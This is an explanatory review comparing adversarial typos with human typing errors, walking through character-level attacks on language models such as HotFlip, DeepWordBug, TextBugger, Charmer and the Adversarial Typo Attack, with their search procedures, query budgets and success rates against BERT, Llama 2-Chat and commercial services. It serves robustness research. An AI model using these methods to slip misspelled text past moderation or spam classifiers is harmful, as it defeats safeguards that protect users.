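# Adversarial Typos and Human Typing Errors: How Alike They Are and What the Difference Means for Risk

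## What separates an adversarial typo from an ordinary typing error?

An adversarial typo is a small spelling change that a search procedure has picked because it makes a particular language model fail. "Language model" here means any program that has learned from examples to classify, translate or write text. Such programs filter spam, moderate comments and answer questions, and the text they process often contains misspellings. Most of these are accidental, but a few come from people trying to get past a filter, and researchers have written programs that search for the misspellings a given model handles worst.

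Changing one letter can change a classifier's answer, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues showed in *HotFlip* (2017). They trained a classifier to sort news reports into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One report described the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday in a mood of optimism, and the classifier labeled it World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP", a single character in a sentence of about a hundred, switched the label to Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

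At a glance, "mooP" could pass for a human typing error. Whether it really resembles one depends on what we compare: the form of the edit or how someone came to make it.

### Four edits and a way to count them

Most typos are made up of four kinds of edit. An insertion adds a character, a deletion leaves one out, a replacement changes one character to another, and a swap reverses two neighboring characters. (Studies of typing usually call the last three omission, substitution and transposition.) *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the four edits with "Colorless green ideas smell furiously", a variant of a nonsense sentence famous in linguistics.

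| Edit | Intended word | Typed word | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | green | greenm | 1 |
| Deletion | Colorless | Coorless | 1 |
| Replacement | ideas | ideaa | 1 |
| Swap | furiously | furioulsy | 2 |

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits, since turning "furiously" into "furioulsy" means replacing the s with an l and the l with an s. Some variants count a swap as one edit.

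Attack designers use edit distance to limit how far an altered text may differ from the original. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) used it to measure human typing errors. They divided the edit distance between the displayed sentence and the typed sentence by the length of the longer one. Typing "riad" for "road", for example, is one edit in four characters, an error rate of 25%. The almost 169,000 volunteers had an average error rate of 1.17% after making any corrections they chose to make.

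However, the formula doesn't account for keyboard layout. "Moof" and "mooP" are both one replacement away from "mood", although f is next to d and p is at the far end of the row above.

### Where a misspelling comes from

A misspelling that a model receives can come from any of four sources. One is a natural typing error, which a person actually made without meaning to. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: slips, in which the finger does something the typist didn't intend; lapses, in which the typist forgets a keystroke; and mistakes, which come from wrong or partial knowledge. Someone who types "acheive" because they believe that is the correct spelling has hit every key they meant to, but has still made a natural error in this broad sense.

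A deliberate respelling is a misspelling that a person makes on purpose, for emphasis, for play or to avoid a filter. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from text that people had written online, including "diiirty", "de-pres-sion", "republikan" and "democRATs".

Random typos come from a program that draws edits by chance from a stated set, without using any information about the model. The set may be crude, with any letter replacing any other, or it may imitate the errors people make. Zhao and colleagues built MulTypo, a generator of the second kind, which follows the keyboard layout of each language. Its errors are still simulated, so they resemble real ones only as closely as the generator's rules allow.

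Adversarial typos come from a search that keeps an edit because the model fails on it. The definition depends on how the edit was selected, not on its form, so the same string can also be a human error or random noise. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) changed "inspire" to "inspird" in a film review. A hurried typist or a random generator might produce the same string, but here it was an adversarial typo because the program had selected "inspire" as a word that mattered to the model's prediction.

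Surveys can blur the difference between adversarial typos and ordinary typing errors. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks by the replacements they permit, with separate categories for "any replacement", "human errors" and "visually similar" characters. An attack in the "human errors" category may use neighboring keys or a published list of common misspellings, so each candidate edit looks human. But the attack still chooses among the candidates by their effect on the model, which a typist making a mistake does not do.

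An attack program needs information about the model to choose its typos. In a white-box attack such as HotFlip, the program has access to the model's internals and uses gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would grow if a given part of the input changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the program receives only the model's output, typically a label and a confidence score, so it submits altered texts and checks how the score changes. Le and colleagues turned their collection of human respellings into an attack of this type. Random typos require no access to the model, so they are the natural baseline for measuring how much the search for damaging typos contributes.

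### What the model receives

Human readers see "inspird" as "inspire" with a wrong last letter. But a modern language model receives text only after a tokenizer has cut it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entries in that vocabulary, and the model has learned from many sentences how each one is used. A misspelled word usually has no entry, so the tokenizer assembles it from shorter ones. The tokenizer of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, cut "inspird" into "ins", "pi" and "rd", none of which suggests inspiration.

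Worse, a fragment may have its own meaning. BERT's tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that the tokenizer splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", and that "nat" is also a word for someone who campaigns for a country's independence.

Newer tokenizers still have this problem. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), adding an extra s to "assembly" turns a single familiar token into "ass" followed by "sembly". Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging pieces that often appear side by side, and "sembly" is left over from an intermediate merge. It appears so rarely in ordinary text that a model may have had little chance to learn how to handle it.

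The size of the disturbance therefore has little to do with edit distance. Sun and colleagues also give the example "robustnesss", with an extra s, which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust", "ness" and "s". Like "inspird", it is one edit away from the correct word, but "robust", the part that carries the meaning, stays whole.

Broken tokens cannot explain "mooP", though, because the classifier in HotFlip had no such tokenizer and computed each word's representation directly from its characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that changing one letter could still move a word's representation closer to other words than to the original. The words nearest to "loral", an altered "local", were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

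### How people err at the keyboard

When people hit a wrong key, it is usually a near one. *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing* (Grudin, 1983) compared six professional typists with high-school beginners. The next key in the same row accounted for 59% of the beginners' wrong-key errors and 31% of the professionals'. The adjacent key in the same column, which the same finger normally strikes, accounted for another 8% and 16%, respectively. Within a row, the error rate falls quickly beyond the immediate neighbor.

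Typists also leave letters out or type them twice. Grudin's professional typists rarely left out the first letter of a word and most often left out one of the next few. Insertions often happen because one finger hits two keys. Typists can also double the wrong letter, as in "bokk" for "book", an example from the glossary in *Studies of Typing from the LNR Typing Research Group* (Gentner, Grudin and colleagues, 1982).

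About 80% of the professionals' swaps involved letters typed by different hands, as in "teh" for "the", where one hand gets ahead of the other. Among beginners, the share was 60%.

How common each type of edit is depends on who is typing and on what. Grudin's professionals made more insertions than any other error. In Dhakal and colleagues' much larger and more recent sample, replacements were the most common at 1.65%, followed by deletions at 0.80% and insertions at 0.67%. These figures come from a subset of 783 volunteers. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020) also found that replacements, insertions and deletions were the most common edits in a collection of typos from Twitter, while swaps and repeated letters were relatively rare.

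People make more typing errors in longer words. Zhao and colleagues build this into their typo generator, MulTypo, by weighting each word by the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to receive a typo as a four-letter one. MulTypo is also more likely to place a typo later in a word than earlier.

### Five things "natural" can mean

Writers on adversarial typos often call an edit "natural" or "human-like". They may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

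An edit can be one that human typists are likely to make. "Inspird", which replaces e with d, mostly meets this standard because d lies just below e and the same finger types both. However, Grudin found that, after adjusting for how often each letter occurs, typists tended to hit the more common of two neighboring letters by mistake, and e is more common than d. "MooP", which replaces d with P, meets the standard poorly. Typists use different hands and different fingers for d and p, the two keys are not in mirror-image positions on the keyboard, and the capital also requires the Shift key.

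"Gabrage", for "garbage", is harder to classify. Le and colleagues give it as an example of what TextBugger, an earlier attack, produces. It looks like an ordinary typo because it swaps two adjacent letters, but a trained typist types both r and b with the left index finger, and swaps within one hand are less common than swaps between hands. MulTypo allows only swaps between hands, so it would never produce this typo. That rule is too strict, since 40% of the beginners' swaps were within one hand.

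An edit can also be attested, meaning that it occurs in text written by people. "DemocRATs" qualifies, since Le and colleagues give it as an example of how people write online, but it would be almost impossible to type by accident because the three capitals in the middle spell "RAT". Attestation thus includes deliberate respellings that no model of typing errors would predict. It can also exclude plausible accidents. A seven-letter word such as "inspire" has nearly 400 misspellings a single edit away, and even a large collection of text may lack many that somebody could easily type. Whether an edit counts as attested also depends on the collection and the threshold. Le and colleagues counted a word as present on Reddit only if at least 50 different commenters had used it, and they ran a separate check against 34 million comments on news sites.

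Perceived naturalness is how readily readers believe that a person typed the text. Keyboard statistics can make that belief reasonable, but measuring it requires asking readers. Le and colleagues hold that human examiners can easily flag edits such as "gabrage" as machine-made, but they report no separate measurement for that word. Other readers might well take it for a hurried typist's mistake.

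Another test is whether readers notice the edit. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds per sentence, because more time would have made the typos too easy to find. "Inspird" may slip past a reader at that pace but is unlikely to get past a proofreader. Sun and colleagues also remark that "ut's" for "it's" looks strange to people, even though u is next to i on the keyboard and the slip is a typical human typing error. "DemocRATs" fails this test by design, because its author wants readers to see the word "rat".

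Readers who notice a typo are less likely to doubt that the text is genuine than readers who notice other kinds of alteration. An absurd synonym gives them some reason to suspect a machine, but they will probably blame a misspelling like "inspird" on the typist.

The remaining sense is meaning preservation, which holds when readers understand the altered text to mean the same as the original. HotFlip tries to ensure this by requiring the altered word to be outside the model's vocabulary. This rule allows "mooP" but excludes "moon", a real word that would change the sentence. It also excludes many human errors, because people often type real words by accident, such as "string" for "sting", an example from Dhakal and colleagues.

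Le and colleagues also judge that "gabrage" fails to preserve meaning. Their standard relies on sound: readers recover "republican" from "republikan" because the two sound alike, whereas "gabrage" does not sound like "garbage". The argument is more convincing for another of their examples, "dub" for "dumb", because "dub" is a word in its own right. "Gabrage" is not, and a reader who sees it in a sentence about bins will have little trouble understanding it. "DemocRATs" still refers to the same party but adds an insult, and that change in tone is what matters for detecting abusive comments. A model that ignores capitals receives the same word either way.

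### Criteria for a successful attack

Early researchers often mixed these senses together and defined success differently for each attack. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed a common definition in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. An altered text is a successful adversarial example if it fools the model and meets whichever of four constraints the situation calls for: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and non-suspicion. The paper illustrates a violation of each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the meaning constraint, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar constraint. Scattering digits and stray symbols through the words leaves too little overlap with the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and grammar but makes a reader suspect that someone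 has tampered with the poem.

Morris and colleagues classify attacks that misspell words as meant to satisfy requirements for meaning, overlap and non-suspicion, but not grammar. They consider the meaning preserved as long as readers can correct the misspellings. "Gabrage" would very likely pass this test, which differs from the one Le and colleagues apply. A text with only a few misspellings may still avoid suspicion, but this also depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework may look odd in an academic paper. In some settings suspicion does not matter, because people who download a pirated document, for example, know that someone has altered it and do not care.

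An edit that keeps a text's meaning may still change the right answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" would change the correct label but little else about the text. For typos, the obvious example is a program that grades spelling, because a typo can change the correct grade.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) use two broader properties, validity and naturalness. A text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, for example "positive" for a film review. This is less strict than requiring the meaning to stay the same. The Soweto report would still be a World story even if a reader could not understand "mooP", because its topic does not depend on that word.

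Dyrmishi and colleagues define naturalness as the perception that a human produced the text, and they break it down into four measures. Suspiciousness is the share of texts that readers label as computer-altered. Detectability is the share of altered words that readers can point to, with or without knowing how many there are. Grammaticality concerns errors that readers find in the text, including those the attack introduced. Meaningfulness covers how clear the text is and how well it keeps the original message. Measuring suspiciousness and detectability separately is useful for typos because it distinguishes believing that a computer altered the text from noticing the altered words. The single heading of non-suspicion combines the two.

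Yet Dyrmishi and colleagues applied these measures only to attacks that replace whole words. They left out character edits, arguing that people detect them easily and spelling checkers can reverse them. Both points have some merit, but easy detection would be a reason to exclude typos only if readers took every misspelling as a sign of tampering, which researchers can test by asking them.

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) use both sets of criteria and add another judgment. They show readers the original and altered texts side by side and ask how close the two are, on a scale from 1 to 5. This rating is useful to someone who has both versions and wants to choose the least noticeable change. The person who receives the message has only the altered version, and has to guess from "inspird" what the writer meant and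 whether a person wrote it.

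## How do attacks find the typos that break a model?

Every attack program starts from a text that the model gets right and a limit, k, on the edit distance. It looks for a text within k edits of the original that the model gets wrong. To tell whether an edit helps, the program computes a loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the right answer. HotFlip uses the log-loss, which for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. When "mood" became "mooP" in the Soweto report, the probability of the correct label, World, fell from 57% to at most 5%, so the loss rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0.

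### How many texts there are to check

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, count the possible edits by adding an empty slot before the first character, after the last one and between each pair. "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_", with 11 positions, and a text of any length has twice as many positions as characters, plus one. Each single edit now changes what stands at one position. Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a letter's position is a deletion, and putting a different letter there is a replacement. Since every position can hold any symbol of the alphabet or nothing, the number of candidates for one edit is at most

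(alphabet size + 1) × (2 × length + 1).

For a text of 40 characters and an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, this gives 28 × 81 = 2,268. This figure includes duplicates, such as the two ways of turning "Hello" into "Helo" by deleting an l. It also includes edits that replace a character with itself. Without these, at most 2,147 different altered texts remain.

A computer can run a small model on every single-edit candidate for a 40-character text. But the maximum number of candidates rises to about 5.3 million for two edits and 12.5 billion for three, and many texts are much longer. The longest news report in the collection that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used has 844 characters, which allows up to 47,292 candidates for a single edit even with the same small alphabet.

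Attack programs don't check every combination of edits. Most use a greedy search, which looks for the most damaging single edit, keeps it and starts again from the altered text. This can miss two edits that do little harm separately but a lot together. Attacks differ in how they find each edit, depending largely on whether the program has access to the model's gradients.

### HotFlip: one gradient for all the edits

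HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible replacement without testing each one. It relies on how a character-level model represents text. For each position, the model receives a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet. The entry for the symbol present is 1 and the others are 0, so researchers call the list "one-hot". Changing the last letter of "mood" from d to p lowers the d entry at that position from 1 to 0 and raises the p entry from 0 to 1.

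For every entry, including the ones that are 0, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that entry grows. Multiplying each entry's change by its gradient and adding the results gives a first-order estimate, meaning one that treats the loss as a straight line near the current input. Only two entries change, by −1 and +1, so the estimate is simple:

estimated gain in loss = gradient at the new letter − gradient at the old letter.

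Suppose, in an invented example, that the gradients at the last letter of "mood" are 0.2 for d, 1.1 for p and 0.7 for s. Changing d to p has an estimated gain of 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and changing d to s has one of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If these are the only candidates, a free search picks p and produces "moop". A search limited to neighboring keys cannot use p, because it is on the other side of the keyboard. It picks s, which is next to d, and gives up almost half the estimated gain. (HotFlip's own rule against real words could then get in the way, since "moos" is what a cow does.)

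The program gets its estimates for every letter at every position from one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. Replacing a letter changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the loss may curve in between.

HotFlip can score insertions and deletions the same way because each is a chain of replacements. Inserting a z in the middle of "mood" gives "mozod", which changes the third character from o to z, the fourth from d to o, and the fifth from a blank to d. HotFlip adds up the estimated gains of these three replacements. Longer chains change more of the input and could score higher for that reason alone, so HotFlip divides the total by the square root of twice the number of replacements. The divisor is √6, or about 2.45, for "mozod"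 and √2, or about 1.41, for a single replacement. In tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, about 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several edits. After each edit, it keeps several of the best altered texts, recomputes the gradients for each one and extends them all. It scores a sequence of edits by adding up their estimated gains, each computed on the text just before that edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept 10 texts at a time and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. For a 40-character text, that limit is four edits, which take roughly 40 forward and 40 backward passes. Running the model on every possible replacement at every step would take about 43,000 forward passes.

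The attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues made the classifier mislabel more than nine out of ten news reports with at least 90% confidence. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack needed to change an average of 4.18% of the characters. The attack kept several options open as it searched, and a greedy version that kept only one did worse, particularly at high confidence.

HotFlip is seriously limited, though, because it needs a model that reads characters. If a model uses a tokenizer, its gradients are for tokens, and they don't directly show what would happen if one letter changed and the tokenizer split the word differently. Attackers also usually have no access to a commercial service's gradients.

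### DeepWordBug and TextBugger: important words first

Without gradients, a program can still find which words matter by removing them and seeing how the model's confidence changes. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built DeepWordBug on this idea. They tried four ways of scoring a word, such as "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Each score is the difference between the model's confidence in two texts.

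| Score | Text with the word | Text without it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | The whole sentence | The sentence with an unknown word in place of "favorite" |
| Temporal head | "This is definitely my favorite" | "This is definitely my" |
| Temporal tail | "favorite restaurant" | "restaurant" |
| Combined | The head score plus a weighted tail score | |

DeepWordBug ranks the words by one of these scores and works down the list, making one random edit in each word until it reaches the limit on edit distance. It can use any of the four basic edits, so "computer" might become "comptuer", "computnr", "compter" or "comnputer". Because it doesn't test which misspelling does the most harm, the number of queries it needs grows only in proportion to the number of words.

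Random misspellings were good enough because word-level models at the time had a fixed dictionary and treated everything outside it as the same "unknown" word. "Compter" and "computnr" were therefore the same input. Gao and colleagues found that the type of edit made little difference, except that swaps were less effective because each one used two edits. Dictionary size, which they varied from 5,000 to 20,000 words, hardly mattered either.

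With up to 30 edits per text, the attack using the best scoring method cut a word-level classifier's accuracy by an average of 68% across eight datasets, relative to its accuracy on clean text. That limit allows a large share of a short text to be changed. News reports in one dataset average about 41 words, so 30 edits can misspell almost three-quarters of the words. Emails in another average 190 words, so the same number of edits can misspell about 16%.

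The best score depended on the model. The tail score did best against the word-level classifier. Against a classifier that reads characters, Replace-1 cut accuracy by 49% and the head score by only 11%. Gao and colleagues also ranked characters by the size of their gradients, which requires white-box access, but this cut accuracy by just 22%. They conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of importance. HotFlip uses the gradient differently, to compare particular replacements, but the result shows that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically make an attack stronger.

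TextBugger also starts by ranking words, but it tests its misspellings before choosing one. In the black-box version by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, the program first gives the model each sentence of a document separately. It drops the sentences whose label differs from the document's and sorts the rest by the model's confidence. Within a sentence, it deletes each word in turn and measures how much the confidence falls. (The white-box version skips the sentences and ranks words by their gradients.)

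The program then makes five altered versions, or "bugs", of the most important word. It can insert a space, delete an inner letter, swap two inner letters, replace a character, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. The replacement character is a lookalike, such as a zero for an o, or a neighbor on the keyboard. For "foolish", Li and colleagues list "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The program keeps the version that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to the next word.

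The attack stops when the label changes. It gives up if the altered text becomes too different from the original. To measure the difference, it uses a separate model that converts each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The two lists must have a similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on commercial services that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. It succeeded on every review that the 2018 versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's services had first classified correctly. Against Amazon's service, TextBugger took 4.61 seconds per review and altered 1.2% of the words, while DeepWordBug took 44 seconds, altered 10% of the words and succeeded 68.1% of the time. Amazon's service rated one review 100% negative, but rated it 89% positive after TextBugger altered "Unfortunately", "terrible"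 and "weak" (which became "wea k").

These success rates are not rates for typos alone, because one of the five bugs is a synonym.

### Trying every edit

The attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tries every edit its rules allow, without ranking the words, until one changes the model's answer. If no single edit is enough, it keeps the one that lowered the model's confidence the most and tries all the allowed edits on the remaining words.

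The rules permit the same four edits, but a replacement letter must come from a neighboring key. Edits must leave a word's first and last letters unchanged, and the program skips very common words and words of fewer than four letters. Pruthi and colleagues chose these rules so that people could still read the sentence. They point out that because the search is greedy, the accuracy that remains after an attack of several edits is an upper limit. An exhaustive search might find a more damaging combination.

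An exhaustive search for a single edit works especially well against models that read characters or word pieces. A word-level model treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so the search has very few distinct inputs to try. BERT's tokenizer can split each misspelling differently. There are only six ways to swap neighboring letters inside "beautiful" but about 200 ways to add a letter. In tests on film reviews, a single swap per sentence reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%, and a single added letter reduced it to 46.2%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute such differences to the larger number of possible edits.

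Trying everything is slow on long texts, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed their attack, Charmer, to do nearly as well with fewer queries. It divides the search for each edit into two stages:

1. Charmer puts a space at each position in turn, including the empty slots between characters, and records how much the loss rises. If the position already holds a space, it deletes it.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where the loss was highest and tries every character of the alphabet there, as well as deletion.

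Charmer then makes the edit with the highest loss, which is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. The model's answer is wrong when the loss is above zero. If the model still gives the right answer, Charmer repeats both stages on the altered text, because one edit can change which positions matter.

In the example with 40 characters and 27 symbols, the first stage takes 81 queries and the second 20 × 28 = 560, for a total of 641 instead of 2,268. The 844-character news report takes 2,249 queries instead of 47,292, a much larger saving. Abad Rocamora and colleagues kept 20 positions because keeping more made the attack slower and only slightly more successful. Choosing the positions at random worked much less well, so the test with a space does identify vulnerable positions.

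They also ran the earlier attacks on the same version of BERT, with sentences from a collection of film reviews called SST-2.

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 1.75 |

Charmer changed BERT's answer for every sentence that BERT had classified correctly, usually with one or two edits. DeepWordBug was the fastest but needed more than twice as many edits. It also did better than TextBugger in this comparison, whereas Li and colleagues had found the opposite on commercial services. TextBugger limits how much its edits can change the meaning, which may have made it less effective here because one altered word makes up more of a short sentence than of a long review.

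Abad Rocamora and colleagues then attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model Meta released in 2023. They placed each review sentence between instructions and compared the probabilities the model gave each possible label as its next token. Because larger models take longer to run, they used a faster version of Charmer. It hides each token in turn to find the important ones, tests only the positions inside those, and keeps one position. This attack succeeded on 95.47% of the sentences, with an average of 2.55 edits. A version that also kept one position, but tested all of them, had misled BERT every time with an average of 1.74 edits. The chat model was a little harder to mislead, but changing two or three characters was usually still enough.

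All of these Charmer results come from a search that can put any character from the dataset anywhere in the text. Its success rate falls when rules prevent it from changing the first and last letters, especially if a typo corrector checks the text before the model does.

### The Adversarial Typo Attack: a dictionary of keyboard errors

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) present the Adversarial Typo Attack (ATA), which is meant to produce typos that chatbot users might make. It edits questions that a model answers by reasoning step by step, such as school mathematics problems. The attack uses gradients to choose which words to edit and a dictionary of keyboard errors to choose how to edit them.

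The dictionary contains four types of error: hitting a neighboring key, typing a letter twice, leaving one out and adding an extra space. For each edit, ATA computes the gradients and selects the words where they are largest. It picks one of these words at random, then a random letter in that word, then a random error for that letter. It repeats this draw to build a batch of altered questions, runs the model on each, keeps the best one and starts on the next edit. In one question, "beef jerky" became "beec jerky", and in another, "safe" became "szfe". Both errors replace a letter with one from a neighboring key.

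ATA unusually scores each altered question by how likely the model is to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question", rather than by how far the model has moved from the right answer. It keeps the typo that makes this reply most likely. The same target works for any question, so the program doesn't need to know the correct answer.

The drawback is that refusing to answer and answering wrongly are different failures. In the examples that Gan and colleagues give, the model makes a reasoning mistake instead of refusing. A typo that leads to a confident wrong answer may barely raise the chance of a refusal, and ATA would then miss it. The drops in accuracy that ATA causes may therefore understate those that a more direct search could cause with the same dictionary.

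ATA needs gradients, so it cannot run on a closed model. Gan and colleagues got around this with transfer, finding typos on Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, and then giving the altered questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Accuracy fell by less on those two models than on Mistral-7B.

### Access, cost and allowed edits

The six attacks differ in what information about the model they require, how much work each edit takes, and which edits they allow.

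| Attack | Access to the model | Work for one edit | Allowed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradients for each character | One forward and one backward pass, or more with beam search | Any replacement, insertion or deletion that doesn't produce a word in the model's vocabulary |
| DeepWordBug | Confidence scores | About one query per word, done once for all edits | Random swaps, replacements, deletions and insertions of letters |
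| TextBugger | Confidence scores, or gradients in the white-box version | One query per sentence and one per word to rank them, then five per edited word | Added spaces, inner deletions and swaps, lookalikes, neighboring keys, synonyms |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Confidence scores | One query for every allowed edit | Inner swaps, drops, additions and neighboring keys, except in short or very common words |
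| Charmer | Confidence scores | One query per position, then one per character at 20 positions | Any replacement, insertion or deletion, including spaces |
| ATA | Gradients and the probability of a set reply | One backward pass, then one forward pass per candidate | Neighboring keys, doubled letters, omissions, extra spaces |

Gradients save the most computation. HotFlip uses them to estimate in two passes what Charmer measures with hundreds of queries. However, Charmer's measurements are exact, and its method works on any model that returns scores, regardless of how the tokenizer handles misspelled words. Commercial providers limit free use, which restricts how many queries an attacker can make. Li and colleagues designed TextBugger with this limit in mind.

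The edits an attack allows determine how much its typos can look like human errors. HotFlip and Charmer don't favor neighboring keys, so they would choose p over s in the "mood" example. ATA can replace a letter only with one from a neighboring key. The search by Pruthi and colleagues has the same limit on replacements but can add any letter. DeepWordBug's random edits also ignore the keyboard, but the model doesn't influence them because the search chooses only which words to edit.

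*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most of these attacks were designed for alphabetic languages. People usually type Japanese by entering the sound of a word and letting software convert it into characters. A typical error is therefore a wrong conversion, which swapping letters or substituting a neighboring key cannot imitate. A search for realistic Japanese typos would need different candidate edits but could rank them in the same way.

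### Searches on newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and many chat services now return only text, without the confidence scores that black-box attacks depend on. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that works around this by prompting the model to state its confidence in its answer. The attack uses that figure in place of a probability, in a search similar to TextBugger's. The stated figure is a coarser guide, because a typo may shift the underlying probabilities slightly without changing the stated confidence.

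The attacks in *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could use scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision instead of text: the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list of options, or a level on a scale. One of the twelve attacks is a greedy search over character edits inside words. It doesn't change digits or any wording that the question refers to, and it may send Jev up to 1,024 queries per question.

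The search turned 24.1% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. When Hu and colleagues resent the unaltered requests, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so chance variation explains almost none of the effect. They also used language models to review the altered texts and discarded 27% of them, mainly to remove cases where the edits had changed the correct answer.

This success rate is far below Charmer's, but the two are hard to compare because the tasks and editing rules differ. The query limit probably matters too. For a 40-character text, 1,024 queries cover less than half of the possible single edits, and even Charmer's shortcut would use most of those queries on one edit. Successful attacks on Jev took a median of 578 queries.

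The typos were also fairly specific to Jev. Hu and colleagues gave the same altered texts to eight open models of the same type, without searching for new typos for each one. The typos changed between 6.7% and 12.7% of these models' correct decisions, roughly a quarter to a half of the rate on Jev. An attacker who can only practice on a different model should expect a much weaker effect.

A failed search doesn't show that a text is safe, because a longer search might still find a damaging typo. Ruling that out takes a mathematical proof, and *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides one for a simple type of classifier. The method calculates the most that one edit can change the classifier's scores. If the correct label leads by more than that, no single edit can change the answer. On a standard collection of news reports,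 the paper's specially trained classifier labeled 38.80% of the texts correctly with a guarantee against any one edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%. The remaining texts include some that the classifier mislabeled before any edits and others for which the method could neither find a damaging typo nor rule one out.

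## Do the typos that attacks choose match the ones people make?

The typos that attacks choose only partly match the ones people make. Attacks make the same kinds of edit as typists, and some need no more errors per text than an ordinary typist leaves. But they often put in characters that a typist would hardly ever hit, and unlike accidental typos, they target the words that decide the model's answer. HotFlip is the best attack to start with, because it has few restrictions on characters and Ebrahimi and colleagues reported how often it used each kind of edit.

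### Types of edit

About 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements. It made twice as many deletions as insertions, so about 13% of its edits were deletions and 7% were insertions. The table compares these shares with four counts of human errors. For the last count, Kuznetsov and Urdiales (2021), in *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer*, collected 195,665 misspelled searches from the logs of HubSpot, a software company.

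| Source of the edits | Replacements | Deletions | Insertions | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 80% | 13% | 7% | None |
| Beginners (Grudin) | 75% | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| Six professionals (Grudin) | 4–69% | 5–21% | 17–75% | 3–11% |
| Online volunteers (Dhakal and colleagues) | 53% | 26% | 21% | Not counted |
| Search queries (Kuznetsov and Urdiales) | 39% | 18% | 33% | 11% |

HotFlip's share of replacements is high but close to that of Grudin's beginners. The professionals differed far more from one another than HotFlip does from the beginners. Replacements made up 69% of one professional's errors, while insertions made up 75% of another's. Nobody could tell from the mix of edits alone that a machine had made HotFlip's typos.

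HotFlip's tendency to delete letters more often than it inserts them is a little odder, since the HubSpot users inserted letters almost twice as often as they left them out. Part of that gap exists because Kuznetsov and Urdiales dropped any query that was just the beginning of the correct one, such as "jac" for "jack", in case the user hadn't finished typing. This also removed every genuine typo that lacked only the last letter.

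HotFlip needs two replacements to make a swap. It would also need two edits to make what Shi and colleagues call an alternation error, such as "thses" for "these".

### Characters and positions

The characters that attacks change are easier to distinguish from human typos. Ebrahimi and colleagues list eight altered words to show how far one edit can move a word's representation: "pas!t", "llps" (from "Alps"), "taln" (from "talk"), "loral", "yoTu", "hips" (from "ships"), "actr" and "owered" (from "lowered"). Only "actr" looks like a common slip, though these are illustrations, not a random sample. In "taln" and "loral", the wrong letter isn't next to the right one on the keyboard. Three of the eight edits affect the first letter, which Grudin's professional typists rarely left out.

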